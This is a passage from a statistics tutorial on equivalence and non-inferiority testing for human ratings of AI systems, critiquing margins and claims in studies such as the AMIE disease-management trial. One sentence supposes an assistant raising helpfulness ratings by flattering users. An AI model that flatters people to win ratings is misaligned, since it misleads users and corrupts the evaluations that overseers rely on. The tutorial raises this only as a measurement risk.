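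This justification works only if the known effect still holds. The 0.6-point estimate is uncertain, and it came from other raters, who may have had lower expectations. Effects reported in the literature also tend to be too large, because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published. A cautious researcher therefore uses the lower end of the known effect's confidence interval.

In the translation study's coherent condition, the human translator averaged 91.78 and GPT-4.1 averaged 89.16, and Kim and colleagues placed the two in different groups in their ranking. The 3-point margin is larger than that 2.6-point gap and larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbors in the ranking. Some systems' means also differed between conditions by more than the margin. GemTrans, for example, averaged 82.80 in coherent documents and 86.47 in mixed ones. Each system's mean is based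 on fewer scores than the overall mean, so part of that difference is probably noise, but equivalent overall means don't imply that each system scored the same in both conditions.

### What the sample can detect

Researchers who can't say how large a difference matters sometimes set the margin based on their resources. Lakens suggests that, if they have no better justification, they can use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This makes the study's limits explicit, and other researchers who care about smaller differences can then collect more data.

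A margin chosen this way gets wider as the sample gets smaller. For TOST, assuming the running example's standard deviation and no true difference, the margin with ten raters per group is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Finding equivalence within 1.5 points shows very little, since a 1.5-point drop would take the current assistant from 4.8 to 3.3.

A related rule, which the psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed for replications, sets the bound at the effect that an earlier study had 33% power to find, meaning the study would miss it two times out of three. If new data rule out an effect that large, the earlier study was too small to be informative about whatever difference exists. Simonsohn compares such a study to a telescope too small to show the planet its owner reports seeing. The organic-food replication in Lakens's example took its bounds from this rule.

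| Raters per group | Margin that TOST passes 80% of the time | Effect with 33% power in a difference test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.79 points |
| 20 | 1.0 point | 0.54 points |
| 100 | 0.45 points | 0.24 points |

Suppose an earlier study with ten raters per group reported that the new assistant was much better than the current one. Simonsohn's rule gives bounds of ±0.79 for a replication. A replication with 100 raters per group and ratings in the same proportions as the running data has a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.44, well inside those bounds. This would cast doubt on the earlier study, but it would not show that the assistants are equivalent for users, because a difference of 0.4 points might still matter. The bounds also depend on the earlier study's sample size, and would have been ±1.2 if it had used only five raters per group. The rule is a way to judge the earlier study's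 evidence, and the 33% power level it uses is a convention.

### When symmetric bounds are wrong

All the bounds so far lie equally far from zero in both directions. That makes sense if the two conditions have the same standing, or if errors in either direction are equally bad. A developer who would welcome an improvement can set the two bounds separately. With bounds of −1 and +1.5, the data in the running example would have shown equivalence (p = 0.012). The developer can also set the upper bound to infinity, which the next section covers.

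The translation study also had an expected direction. If the annotators had registered incoherence, they would have scored the mixed documents lower, and coherent minus mixed would have been positive. The upper end of the interval is 0.04, so the data rule out all but a tiny penalty for incoherence. The lower end, −2.05, would mean that the mixed documents scored higher, which nobody had predicted. The main claim, that annotators don't penalize incoherence in their scores, therefore hardly depends on the 3-point margin, and the symmetric bounds make the evidence for it look weaker than it is.

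A rating scale's ceiling can also make symmetric bounds unsuitable. In the earlier example of an easy task, the current assistant averaged 6.5 out of 7. With an upper bound of +1, the researcher has to rule out a mean of 7.5, which the scale doesn't allow.

Bounds on a ratio should be reciprocals of each other, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which product or assistant is in the numerator. Drug regulators, for example, generally require the ratio of a generic's exposure to the original's to lie between 80% and 125% (1/0.8 = 1.25). Bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the relative effect also meet this condition, because they correspond to win odds of 0.43 and 2.33. Bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 on the win odds don't meet it, because the reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25.

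### Bounds on preferences when most pairs are tied

In many AI studies, people choose which of two outputs they prefer. The bound in these studies is usually a percentage, such as the 10% threshold in a 2019 dialogue-system study discussed in a later section. The meaning of this percentage depends on how the researcher counts ties.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that lets software recognize AI-generated text. They produced 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, with a watermark on one answer in each pair. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The watermarked answer won 643 pairs, the plain answer won 620, and the other 79% counted as ties. The equivalence bounds were ±5 percentage points for the difference between the two win rates, calculated over all pairs. The 90% interval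 for that difference ran from −0.6 to 1.4 points, well inside the bounds.

Sander and colleagues don't argue for the 5%, but they do argue for keeping ties in the total, because a tie is direct evidence that annotators saw no difference in quality. That is reasonable for most ties, but in 706 of the 4,737, the three annotators gave three different judgments, which shows disagreement. In another 1,157, the majority found both answers equally bad. The watermark may have been harmless in those pairs, but annotators may also have stopped looking for differences between two poor answers.

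Counting ties also loosens the bound for people who have a preference. A 5% bound on 6,000 pairs allows 300 more losses than wins. Only 1,263 pairs had a winner, so at the bound the watermarked answers would lose about 62% of those pairs and win about 38%. A developer might well consider that a noticeable loss of quality. The same 5% bound also means different things in different languages.

| Language | Pairs with a winner | Split among those pairs at the 5% bound | Result of TOST |
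|---|---|---|---|
| English | 270 of 2,000 | 69 to 31 | Equivalent |
| Chinese | 158 of 1,000 | 66 to 34 | Equivalent |
| Arabic | 382 of 1,000 | 57 to 43 | Not shown (p = 0.062) |

Arabic annotators had a preference most often, which widened the interval and made the bound stricter for the decided pairs. The conclusion for all languages combined doesn't depend on how ties are treated. Among the 1,263 decided pairs, the watermarked answer won 50.9%, with a 90% interval from about 48.6% to 53.2%, so even a bound of 54 to 46 would have been wide enough to show equivalence. English alone would have needed a bound of roughly 60 to 40.

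The audio study shows that a finding of equivalence can depend on the measure. The two models' mean ratings were equivalent within ±0.25. But listeners rated the small model higher in 27.9% of the 330 comparisons and lower in 22.1%, with ties in the other half. Its estimated net lead of 5.8 percentage points is outside the ±5-point bounds of the watermark study.

### How much the result depends on the bound

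The clearest example is a study that measured success rates rather than ratings. In *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), language models tutored simulated students in mathematics, and another language model judged whether each student could then solve a new problem. Some tutors received a correct diagnosis of the student's mistake, some made their own diagnosis, and some had none. Each of the six conditions had 530 dialogues, and success rates ranged from 76.6% to 81.3%.

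Six conditions make 15 pairs. With bounds of ±5 percentage points, 3 pairs showed equivalence, and with bounds of ±10 points, all 15 did. Readers can work out the results for bounds in between from the six success rates.

| Bounds, in percentage points | Comparisons that show equivalence |
|---|---|
| ±4 | 0 of 15 |
| ±5 | 3 of 15 |
| ±6 | 6 of 15 |
| ±7 | 12 of 15 |
| ±8 | 13 of 15 |
| ±9 | 15 of 15 |

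The steep rise follows from the width of the intervals. Each 90% interval extends about 4 points on either side of the observed difference, so no comparison can pass with bounds of ±4, and only those with observed differences under about 0.9 points can pass with bounds of ±5. The largest observed difference was 4.7 points, and that comparison needs bounds of nearly ±9 to pass.

Lee and colleagues report both bounds and rightly conclude that diagnostic help might still improve success by around 5 points in most of the comparisons. Their difference test had 80% power for effects of at least 7 points but only 56% for an effect of 5. A researcher who had reported only the 10-point bound could have written that all six conditions were equivalent, which would have misled a school willing to pay for a 5-point gain.

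### Bounds set after seeing the data

Since the bound matters this much, a researcher who has already seen the ratings can choose one that gives the desired answer. In the running example, the 90% interval ends at 1.05, so the test fails with a margin of 1 and passes with a margin of 1.1. Campbell and Gustafson's objection to margins based on the observed standard deviation applies here too. They also recognize that fixing a margin in advance is hard, because the test has little power if the margin is too narrow, and the claim of equivalence is meaningless if it is too wide.

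Researchers who choose a margin after seeing the data often do so for innocent reasons. For example, a researcher plans a difference test and gets a non-significant result, and a reviewer then asks for an equivalence test. The researcher has to choose a margin at that point, and knowing the results may influence the choice.

Part of the statistical guarantee still holds in that situation. Bounds that pass TOST always contain the extended 95% interval described earlier, and that interval misses the true difference at most 5% of the time. So a researcher who chooses 1.1 points after the fact can still say, with the usual error rate, that the difference is smaller than 1.1 points. But they can no longer convincingly say that a difference of up to 1.1 points doesn't matter, because they made that judgment knowing which margin would pass. The guarantee also applies only to margins in raw points.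 A margin of half the observed standard deviation doesn't support the claim that the difference is below half the true standard deviation.

In pre-registration, the researcher publishes the bounds and their justification with a date before collecting ratings, so readers can check that the data played no part. Kim and colleagues describe their margins as specified in advance, although one of their arguments for 3 points relies on the standard deviation of the scores they collected. Stylianou and colleagues call their margin predefined, but they ran the equivalence test after the difference test had come out non-significant. These facts don't show that the ratings influenced either margin, but a dated registration would let readers rule out that possibility. A registered margin can still be too wide, so a researcher who registers two points on a seven-point scale can pass the test honestly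 and still have a useless claim.

Another reply is to report the result under several bounds, as the tutoring study did. This is informative only if the test could fail at some of them. Kim and colleagues report results for 5 and 7 points alongside 3 "for transparency", but they point out that equivalence at 3 points implies equivalence at any larger margin. A result for 2 points would have been more informative, because the main comparison narrowly fails the test at that margin.

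The simplest approach is to report the smallest bound at which the equivalence test would pass, which some statisticians call the least equivalent allowable difference. For symmetric bounds, this is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Readers can compare it with whatever margin they find reasonable.

| Comparison | Bound used | Smallest bound that would pass |
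|---|---|---|
| Running data, ten raters per group | 1 point (of 1–7) | 1.05 |
| Kim and colleagues, coherent and mixed documents | 3 points (of 0–100) | 2.05 |
| Stylianou and colleagues, two audio models | 0.25 points (of 1–5) | 0.23 |
| Sander and colleagues, all languages | 5 percentage points | 1.4 |
| Sander and colleagues, Arabic | 5 percentage points | 5.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, 15 comparisons | 5 and 10 percentage points | 4.7 to 8.8 |

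The watermark result for all languages falls well within its equivalence bound, and the audio result only just does. But the smallest bound at which a result passes doesn't show whether a difference of that size matters, and a researcher can still write "equivalent within 1.05 points" as if 1.05 points were obviously small.

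## Tests with one bound left open

A researcher who only wants to show that a new assistant is not clearly worse can set the upper equivalence bound to infinity. This turns TOST into a non-inferiority test, which is easier to pass and supports a narrower claim. Leaving the bound open also removes a safeguard, so it needs its own justification.

### How an infinite bound removes one test

In the running example, the test against the upper bound U uses t_U = (0.2 − U) / 0.49. As U grows, this test's p-value shrinks, while the test against the lower bound of −1 stays the same.

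| Upper bound | p, lower test | p, upper test | p, TOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| +1.5 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| +2 | 0.012 | below 0.001 | 0.012 |
| +∞ | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |

With an infinite upper bound, t_U is minus infinity and its p-value is 0, whatever the ratings are. TOST reports the larger of the two p-values, so the lower test alone decides the result. The same is true of any upper bound above 1.4 here, because 1.4 is as far above the observed difference of 0.2 as the lower bound of −1 is below it. Two means on a seven-point scale can't differ by more than 6, so a test with an upper bound above 6 tests the same claim as one with an infinite upper bound.

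A non-inferiority test uses only the lower end of the 90% confidence interval, −0.65, which is above the lower bound of −1. For rank tests, the researcher likewise runs only one of the two one-sided tests. With the upper bound open, the shifted Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.017, and the Brunner-Munzel test with a lower bound of 0.3 on the relative effect gives p ≈ 0.04.

### Names for the one-sided tests

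The names are easy to confuse. The table assumes that the difference is new minus current and that higher ratings are better.

| Name | Finite bound | Open bound | Claim if the test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority test | Lower | Upper | The new assistant is not worse by the margin or more |
| Non-superiority test | Upper | Lower | The new assistant is not better by the margin or more |
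| "Test for inferiority" (Lakens) | Upper | Lower | The effect is smaller than the upper bound |

The last two are the same test. The name "test for inferiority" is unfortunate because it suggests evidence that something is worse. Lakens uses it in replications to test whether an effect is too small for the earlier study to have reliably detected. Both times he describes the test, he writes that the lower bound should be infinity, but he means minus infinity. A lower bound of plus infinity would make t_L minus infinity and its p-value 1, so the test could never pass.

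Lakens's organic-food example also shows how easy it is to test the wrong side. He suggests that the replication could report only the test against the upper bound (p = 0.004). But he calculated the difference as the control group's mean minus the organic-food group's, and the original study had found harsher judgments after organic food. If harsher judgments get higher scores, the original effect is a negative difference, and the lower bound is the one that matters. The conclusion still holds because the test against that bound also passed (p = 0.001).

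Some researchers use only one test but still call it TOST. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to several people, to anyone in general or to one specific person. He predicted that the best model would not be significantly worse than selected human annotators on the last category. Using a margin of two percentage points, he reports "two one-sided t-tests (TOST) for non-inferiority" and a single p-value, 0.037, for the lower bound. That is the right p-value for a non-inferiority claim, but a reader who sees "TOST" may wrongly conclude that the model and the humans performed equivalently.

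### The same ratings read in two ways

Suppose the ratings in the running example answer the question "How helpful was the assistant?" Lower ratings are worse, so the researcher keeps the lower bound of −1 and leaves the upper one open. The test passes with p ≈ 0.012, rejecting the hypothesis that the new assistant is less helpful by a point or more.

Suppose the same numbers are ratings for "How misleading was the answer?", with 7 as the worst. The new assistant's mean of 5.0 is now slightly worse than the current one's 4.8. Because higher ratings are worse, the researcher keeps the upper bound and opens the lower one. The test fails (p ≈ 0.06) because the data don't quite rule out that the new assistant's answers are a full point more misleading on average.

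Running the helpfulness analysis on the misleadingness ratings would give p = 0.012, but this would show only that the new assistant was not *less* misleading by a point or more. A researcher could misread it as showing that the new assistant was no more misleading.

Written rules can lead readers to check the wrong bound. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, tells engineering students to claim non-inferiority if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above minus the margin. That is correct for accuracy, where higher is better. His worked example is about delay, where lower is better, so the interval has to lie below plus the margin. The example passes either way because its interval runs from −1.1% to +1.4% and the margin is 2%.

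*CrownGen* (2025) compared an AI-assisted process for designing dental crowns with a manual one, using reader scores from 1 to 3. The text defines the difference as manual minus assisted, but the formula beside it is assisted minus manual. The stated criterion is that the lower end of the interval must exceed −0.10. Meeting it shows non-inferiority only if the difference is assisted minus manual. If the difference is manual minus assisted, the same result shows that the assisted crowns were not better by 0.10 or more. Stating the order of subtraction, the harmful direction and the finite bound together prevents this confusion.

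### The argument for an open bound

The case for leaving a bound open rests on three premises:

1. A difference in one direction does no harm, however large it is.
2. The claim concerns only the other direction.
3. The researcher decided both of these before seeing the data.

If all three hold, a test against the harmless side would only add a way to fail for a reason nobody cares about. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), for example, compares ConvFill, a voice assistant designed to respond quickly, with a system that uses a frontier model. Each system received 54 sets of ratings on eight qualities, and the paper uses rank-based TOST with a margin of half a point. Six qualities passed and two failed.

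| Quality | Frontier system's mean | ConvFill's mean | TOST | Test that ConvFill is not worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 3.46 | 4.24 | Fails | Passes (p < 0.001) |
| Naturalness | 4.41 | 3.83 | Fails | Fails (p = 0.459) |
| Coherence | 4.61 | 4.15 | Passes | Passes (p = 0.010) |

ConvFill fails TOST on both latency, where users liked it better, and naturalness, where they liked it less. A developer needs to tell these two results apart. With the bound on the harmless side left open, ConvFill passes on latency but still fails on naturalness.

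Leaving one bound open does not fix a weak test of the other. ConvFill passes easily even though its coherence is 0.46 points lower, almost the whole half-point margin. Because the ratings are whole numbers, shifting them by half a point only breaks ties. The shifted test checks whether the frontier system wins outright in fewer than half of all pairs, and it won about 37% of them. With a gap that close to the margin, ConvFill could not have passed a t-test on the means.

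*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) relates people's performance on creative tasks to a score that compares their answers with AI-written ones. The researchers chose a one-sided non-inferiority criterion over two-sided equivalence because they asked only whether higher scores went with "meaningfully poorer outcomes".

Safety studies also often meet the conditions for leaving one bound open. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes standards for measuring how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. It recommends running an equivalence test such as TOST before calling a model safe, instead of relying on "no significant difference". A model that made malicious users less capable would not be a safety problem, so an upper bound on the increase would be enough.

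The premises apply to one outcome at a time. A new assistant might get higher helpfulness ratings by flattering its users, and a test with no upper bound on helpfulness would not detect this. Adding a finite upper bound would not reliably detect it either, because flattery can raise ratings by less than the margin. It is better to measure the suspected harm separately and test it with its own bound.

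### Ratings that can be too high

For trust ratings, a change in either direction can be harmful. Users who trust a reliable assistant less than before ignore good answers, and users who trust an unreliable one more stop checking it for mistakes.

Suppose the ratings in the running data are responses to "How much would you rely on this assistant without checking?" and the two assistants are equally accurate. A non-inferiority test passes with p = 0.012, but the data don't rule out a full-point rise in trust, which the new assistant's accuracy wouldn't justify. The first premise is therefore false, so the researcher needs TOST, which this study fails. If the new assistant were much more accurate, equal trust would be the wrong goal, and the researcher should compare trust with accuracy instead.

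A test needs both bounds when the claim is that people can't tell two things apart. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a method for testing whether people notice images altered to fool an AI system. Participants rate real and altered images on a five-point scale, and the altered images pass only if TOST shows that the mean ratings are equivalent. Altered images rated well above the real ones would also fail, since a difference in either direction means that people respond differently to the two kinds.

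### A large gain over a weak comparison

An open bound lets any improvement pass, including one that results from a flaw in the study. Suppose the new assistant's true mean rating is 3.6 and the current one's is 4.8. During the study, a server fault slows the current assistant, and its mean drops to 2.8. The new assistant is now 0.8 points ahead. If the scatter is the same as before, the non-inferiority test passes with p of about 0.001, and the developer replaces a better assistant with a worse one.

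TOST with bounds of ±1 would have failed (p ≈ 0.34), but only by luck. It would also have failed if the true difference had been an improvement of 0.8 points, and it would have missed a smaller fault that made the two means equal. Checking the current assistant's ratings against its usual average is more reliable. If it usually averages 4.8 and suddenly averages 2.8, the researcher should find out why before interpreting the test. Drug researchers have the same concern, because an established medicine may work less well in a new trial than in the trials that showed it was effective.

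Krishnamachari advises comparing a new method with the strongest reasonable alternative and writes that a good result against a strawman "is worth almost nothing". A weak comparison is more tempting than usual in a non-inferiority study, because it makes the test easier to pass and readers are less suspicious of a modestly worded claim.

### When both groups are at the floor

Suppose raters judge how misleading two assistants are, but the questions are so easy that neither assistant gets anything wrong. For the current assistant, nine people answer 1 and one answers 2. For the new assistant, eight answer 1 and two answer 2. The means differ by 0.1 with a standard error of 0.17, so the new assistant passes the non-inferiority test with p far below 0.001. An assistant that invents answers to hard questions might have received the same ratings.

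This study lacks what statisticians call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. A study that finds a difference must have been able to detect it, but a successful non-inferiority test doesn't show this ability, since the groups may look alike only because the study couldn't tell them apart.

Lakens describes this as an inherent asymmetry between showing an effect and showing the absence of one. He adds that hiding the conditions from the experimenter doesn't solve the problem, because someone can lower the quality of the data in every condition without knowing which is which. Sharing all materials helps, but he thinks only an independent replication could fully satisfy a sceptic.

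Careless raters have a similar effect. Suppose the new assistant is truly 1.4 points less helpful, and half of the raters in each group click at random. The random answers average 4 for both assistants, so the expected gap shrinks to 0.7, inside the one-point margin. They also add scatter, which makes a small study more likely to fail the non-inferiority test. But a larger sample makes the test more likely to pass wrongly, and with 400 raters per group it would do so about 80% of the time.

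*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used TOST to compare eight models that all scored at the ceiling of its measure. It tested all 28 pairs with bounds of ±5 percentage points, and repeated the tests at ±3 and ±7 points. These tests can show that the models score alike on the paper's 62 questions, but ceiling scores leave little room for differences, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would compare on harder questions.

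The best protection is a third condition that should get worse ratings. Drug trials sometimes include a placebo group for this reason. An AI study could include an older assistant, or one instructed to give plausible but wrong answers. If raters mark it as clearly more misleading, the study can detect that kind of harm. If they don't, a pass for the new assistant is uninformative.

The third condition has to differ in the relevant way. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam et al., 2026) tests whether a company's detector of AI-generated speech works equally well regardless of what is said and who says it. As a sanity check, the paper cites the detector's overall accuracy of 98.3%, which shows that it can tell real speech from fake. The paper also splits the recordings at random, which shows how large a difference chance alone produces. Neither check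 shows that the study would have detected a dependence on content. That would have required running the same recordings through a detector known to depend on content, to see whether the dependence showed up.

### A bound opened after seeing the ratings

Suppose a researcher plans TOST on the data from the running example, gets p = 0.06 from the upper test, and then decides that improvements are harmless. The lower test passes with p = 0.012, so the researcher relabels the study as a non-inferiority study.

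The statement "the new assistant is not worse by one point or more" still has a 5% error rate. Even a researcher who always reports whichever of the two tests passes makes a false statement at most 5% of the time, because the true difference can't be beyond both bounds at once.

The 90% interval in the running example is narrower than the distance between the bounds, so it can't extend past both. With this much scatter, at least one of the two tests passes whatever the average ratings are. A researcher who chooses the harmless direction after seeing the results can therefore always report a success. Readers would notice if someone called a decline in helpfulness harmless, but a researcher could defend either direction for ratings such as formality, length of answer or trust.

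To be honest about the result, researchers should report that the planned TOST failed to show equivalence and then state which differences the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes this approach to margins derived from the data, which it calls "exclusion bounds", and treats a result as inconclusive if the bound is larger than a defensible margin. For the running data, the researcher could write that the study was designed to show equivalence and did not, but that it excludes a drop of more than 0.65 points.

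### Alpha of 0.05 or 0.025

TOST normally runs each test at 0.05, which corresponds to a 90% interval. Many non-inferiority studies use 0.025 instead, which corresponds to the 95% interval that *CrownGen* and Krishnamachari use. The stricter level matches an ordinary two-sided difference test, which has a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring the new condition better. It also lets a researcher check for non-inferiority and then superiority with the same interval.

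Even large medical trials differ in the confidence level they use. Of the three that Müller and colleagues list, AMPLIFY, which tested a treatment for blood clots, and SECOND-LINE, which compared HIV treatments, used 95% intervals. CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, used a 90% interval. Its outcome was the need for more antibiotics, so the upper bound had to stay below the margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The upper bound of a 95% interval would have been about 4.7, which is also within the margin.

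In the running example, the helpfulness test also passes at both levels, 0.05 and 0.025, with p = 0.012. The Brunner-Munzel version (p ≈ 0.04) and Hartmann's result (p = 0.037) pass only at 0.05.

Testing at 0.025 instead of 0.05 requires about 27% more raters for 80% power. With a one-point margin and the running example's scatter, that means about 20 raters per group instead of about 16, which is still slightly fewer than the 21 or 22 that TOST requires at 0.05.

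The choice of alpha should depend on how much harm a false claim would do. In a non-inferiority test, alpha limits the chance of declaring a harmful change acceptable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that in studies of dangerous capabilities, overlooking a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. It asks for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, instead of the usual 80%. For non-inferiority, the same priority calls for a small alpha, so 0.025 or lower is easier to defend than 0.05. For a routine change to an assistant's tone, 0.05 is reasonable. In either case, the researcher has to choose before seeing the data, because the choice determines the result when the p-value falls between 0.025 and 0.05.

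### Which claims remain allowed

If the helpfulness test passes, the researcher can write that the new assistant is "not worse by one point or more on a seven-point helpfulness scale" and should give the alpha. "Non-inferior with a margin of one point" means the same. "Equivalent" and "the same" would overstate the result because they rule out a large improvement, which the test did not check for. "As good as" would also overstate it because it rules out a small decline, which the margin permits.

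A non-inferiority claim also doesn't carry over from one release to the next. Suppose each new version of an assistant is 0.4 points worse than the last. With 100 raters per group and a one-point margin, each version would almost always pass against its predecessor, but after five releases the assistant would be 2 points worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its bounds don't limit the slow accumulation of small changes over repeated rounds. A developer can avoid this by testing every release against one fixed reference version.

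### The AMIE disease-management study

The best-known recent claim that human ratings show a conversational AI to be non-inferior concerns AMIE, the Google system from the urgent-care trial in the first section. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that plans treatment over several visits. Patient actors played 100 invented cases by text chat, each over three visits, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged them on 15 questions, such as whether the overall plan was appropriate.

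Nine questions had yes-or-no answers. The others used four-point or five-point scales, and the researchers counted only the top two options as favourable. They then compared the shares of favourable ratings with McNemar tests, which are for paired yes-or-no outcomes and use only the cases where one side alone got a favourable rating. The null hypothesis is that each side is equally likely to be the one rated favourably in those cases, so this is a difference test. The preprint nevertheless states that AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the physicians', and its statistical section contains no margin.

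The version published in *Nature* in June 2026, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't add one. It describes the same McNemar tests and repeats the claim of non-inferiority. The contents list of its supplement includes an analysis of agreement between raters but no non-inferiority analysis. In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the McNemar tests appropriate because the data are paired and have two categories. They are appropriate for detecting a difference, but they don't test for non-inferiority.

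The published study improved the ratings by using 30 specialists instead of the preprint's 10 and taking the median or majority of three ratings for each plan. AMIE's results were stronger than in the preprint, where 88% of its overall plans at the first visit were appropriate, compared with 74% of the physicians'.

| Question (published version) | Visit | AMIE | Physicians | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
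| Overall plan appropriate | 1 | 95% | 72% | below 0.001 |
| Overall plan appropriate | 2 | 96% | 80% | 0.002 |
| Overall plan appropriate | 3 | 98% | 81% | below 0.001 |
| Avoided inappropriate investigations | 3 | 88% | 90% | 0.841 |
| Selected applicable guidelines | 2 | 92% | 94% | 0.841 |
| Selected applicable guidelines | 3 | 91% | 92% | 1.000 |

The missing margin hardly matters for the overall plan. If AMIE is significantly better, the interval for the difference lies above zero, and therefore above any negative bound, so AMIE is non-inferior at any margin. AMIE also did better in ratings of ten skills, such as monitoring a patient's progress. Across skills, visits and kinds of rater, AMIE had the higher rating in a median of 47% of cases and the physicians in 7%.

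Liévin and colleagues write that AMIE scored at least as well as the physicians on all 15 questions at all three visits, but they also report that the physicians scored slightly higher on some, though not significantly. The claim is weaker for those questions because it relies on a high p-value as evidence of sameness, as the discussion of the urgent-care trial did.

If AMIE's 12 unfavourable ratings for inappropriate investigations at the third visit overlapped with the physicians' 10 only as often as chance would predict, a rough 90% interval for the difference would run from about 9 percentage points worse for AMIE to 5 points better. AMIE would pass with a margin of 10 points at an alpha of 0.05, but not at 0.025, and it would fail with a margin of 5 points at either level. In the preprint, where the second visit's figures were 79% and 83%, the interval would have reached about 13 points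 worse.

Reducing the scales to two categories also hides some changes. If a plan's rating drops from the best option to the next one, it still counts as favourable. The choice of cutoff can change the result too. In the running example, if favourable means 5 or higher, the new assistant gets 70% favourable ratings and the current one 60%, but if it means 6 or 7, both get 30%. A researcher who wants to rule out a small decline in quality should test the full ratings, or at least show that the result doesn't depend on the cutoff.

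Some of the printed p-values can't be right. At the second visit, 100% of AMIE's plans and 97% of the physicians' had appropriate follow-up recommendations, with p below 0.001. With 100 cases, the two can have differed on only three, all in AMIE's favor, which gives an exact McNemar p of 0.25. A referee had asked how the preprint's 100% and 98% could produce p below 0.001. For the first visit, the published text gives 91% against 87% once with p = 0.541 and again with p = 0.014. A gap of four cases in 100 can't give a p-value as low as 0.014 in this test, so the second pair of percentages is probably a copying error. These errors don't affect the large differences in the table.

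The comparison group is a more serious concern. A referee who read example conversations called one physician's behaviour "highly questionable" and unlike that of a real doctor, but found a second example much more typical. The referee asked for all the cases and their grades to be released because "the baseline DOES matter". The physicians worked in Canada and India, while the specialists judged their plans partly against British guidelines. Liévin and colleagues let the physicians use those guidelines without a time limit after each consultation, and acknowledge that text chat with actors differs from ordinary care. If the physicians performed below their usual standard, AMIE could be well ahead in the study without being non-inferior to ordinary care, and changing the margin would not correct for this.

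Some descriptions also used stronger wording. Nature Asia wrote that AMIE "performed as well as real physicians" in management reasoning. The paper itself describes performance on the easier questions of a separate medication quiz as "equivalent". With access to drug information, AMIE answered 73.8% of those questions correctly and the physicians 67.4% (p = 0.071). That result could support a claim that AMIE was not worse on the quiz, but a six-point lead with no equivalence test doesn't support "equivalent".

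## Combining a Mann-Whitney test with an equivalence test in a small study

Many claims about AI systems say that something changed and something else stayed the same, so one test is often not enough. Researchers combine a Mann-Whitney test with TOST in three ways:

- They use the Mann-Whitney test to show that one outcome changed and TOST to show that another did not.
- They run both tests on the same ratings.
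- They run the Mann-Whitney test first and TOST only if the result is not significant.

### One outcome changes and another does not

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to admit uncertainty and wants to claim that it does so more clearly without changing how helpful people find it. Ten people rate each assistant on both qualities. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.01 for clarity and p = 0.75 for helpfulness, where the ratings are those of the running example. TOST gives p = 0.06 for helpfulness, so the study doesn't support the claim that helpfulness is unchanged, although a typical report would conclude that only clarity changed.

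The full claim requires both tests to pass, so each can use a 5% significance level without a correction, as the two tests within TOST do for the same reason. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes this "all-or-none" rule for medical trials that must succeed on every main outcome.

Requiring both tests to succeed lowers power. If each of two independent tests has 80% power, both succeed 64% of the time, as *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power, a trial needs 64 people per group for one outcome and 83 per group if it must succeed on two, according to *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*.

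With ten raters per group and a standard deviation of 1.1, a t-test detects a one-point change in clarity about 49% of the time, and TOST shows equivalence in helpfulness about 26% of the time if helpfulness did not change. If the two results are independent, the developer can make the full claim in only about one study in eight. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 27 raters per group.

The rule is different when researchers test several outcomes and report whichever pass. With two outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can rise to 9.8%, as *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* calculates. The same is true of equivalence tests. The voice-assistant study *Thinking While Speaking* ran TOST on eight qualities at 5% each, and six passed. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00625 and remove two of them, response length (p = 0.007)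 and coherence (p = 0.010). Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does, and would have kept all six results.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies Holm's method to its difference tests but not to its equivalence tests, on the grounds that correction would be "lenient in the wrong direction". That is true of difference tests when a researcher hopes to find no difference, but correcting an equivalence test makes the threshold stricter, so equivalence is harder to claim.

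### Both tests on the same ratings

A difference test and an equivalence test on the same outcome can give four combinations of results. The table uses the Mann-Whitney test for the difference and bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the relative effect for equivalence. The first three rows use the data from the running example, with the same proportions in the larger groups. The last row uses the improved assistant from an earlier section, which each rater scores exactly one point higher than the current one.

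| Comparison | Raters per group | Mann-Whitney p | 90% interval for the relative effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New and current | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 0.77 | Undetermined |
| New and current | 100 | 0.25 | 0.48 to 0.61 | Equivalent |
| New and current | 1,000 | below 0.001 | 0.52 to 0.57 | Different and equivalent |
| Improved and current | 20 | 0.006 | 0.62 to 0.87 | Different |

Running both tests at 5% needs no correction for multiple testing if they use the same measure of difference, because the two claims can't both be false. The claim of a difference is false only if the true difference is zero, and the claim of equivalence is false only if that difference is at or beyond an equivalence bound.

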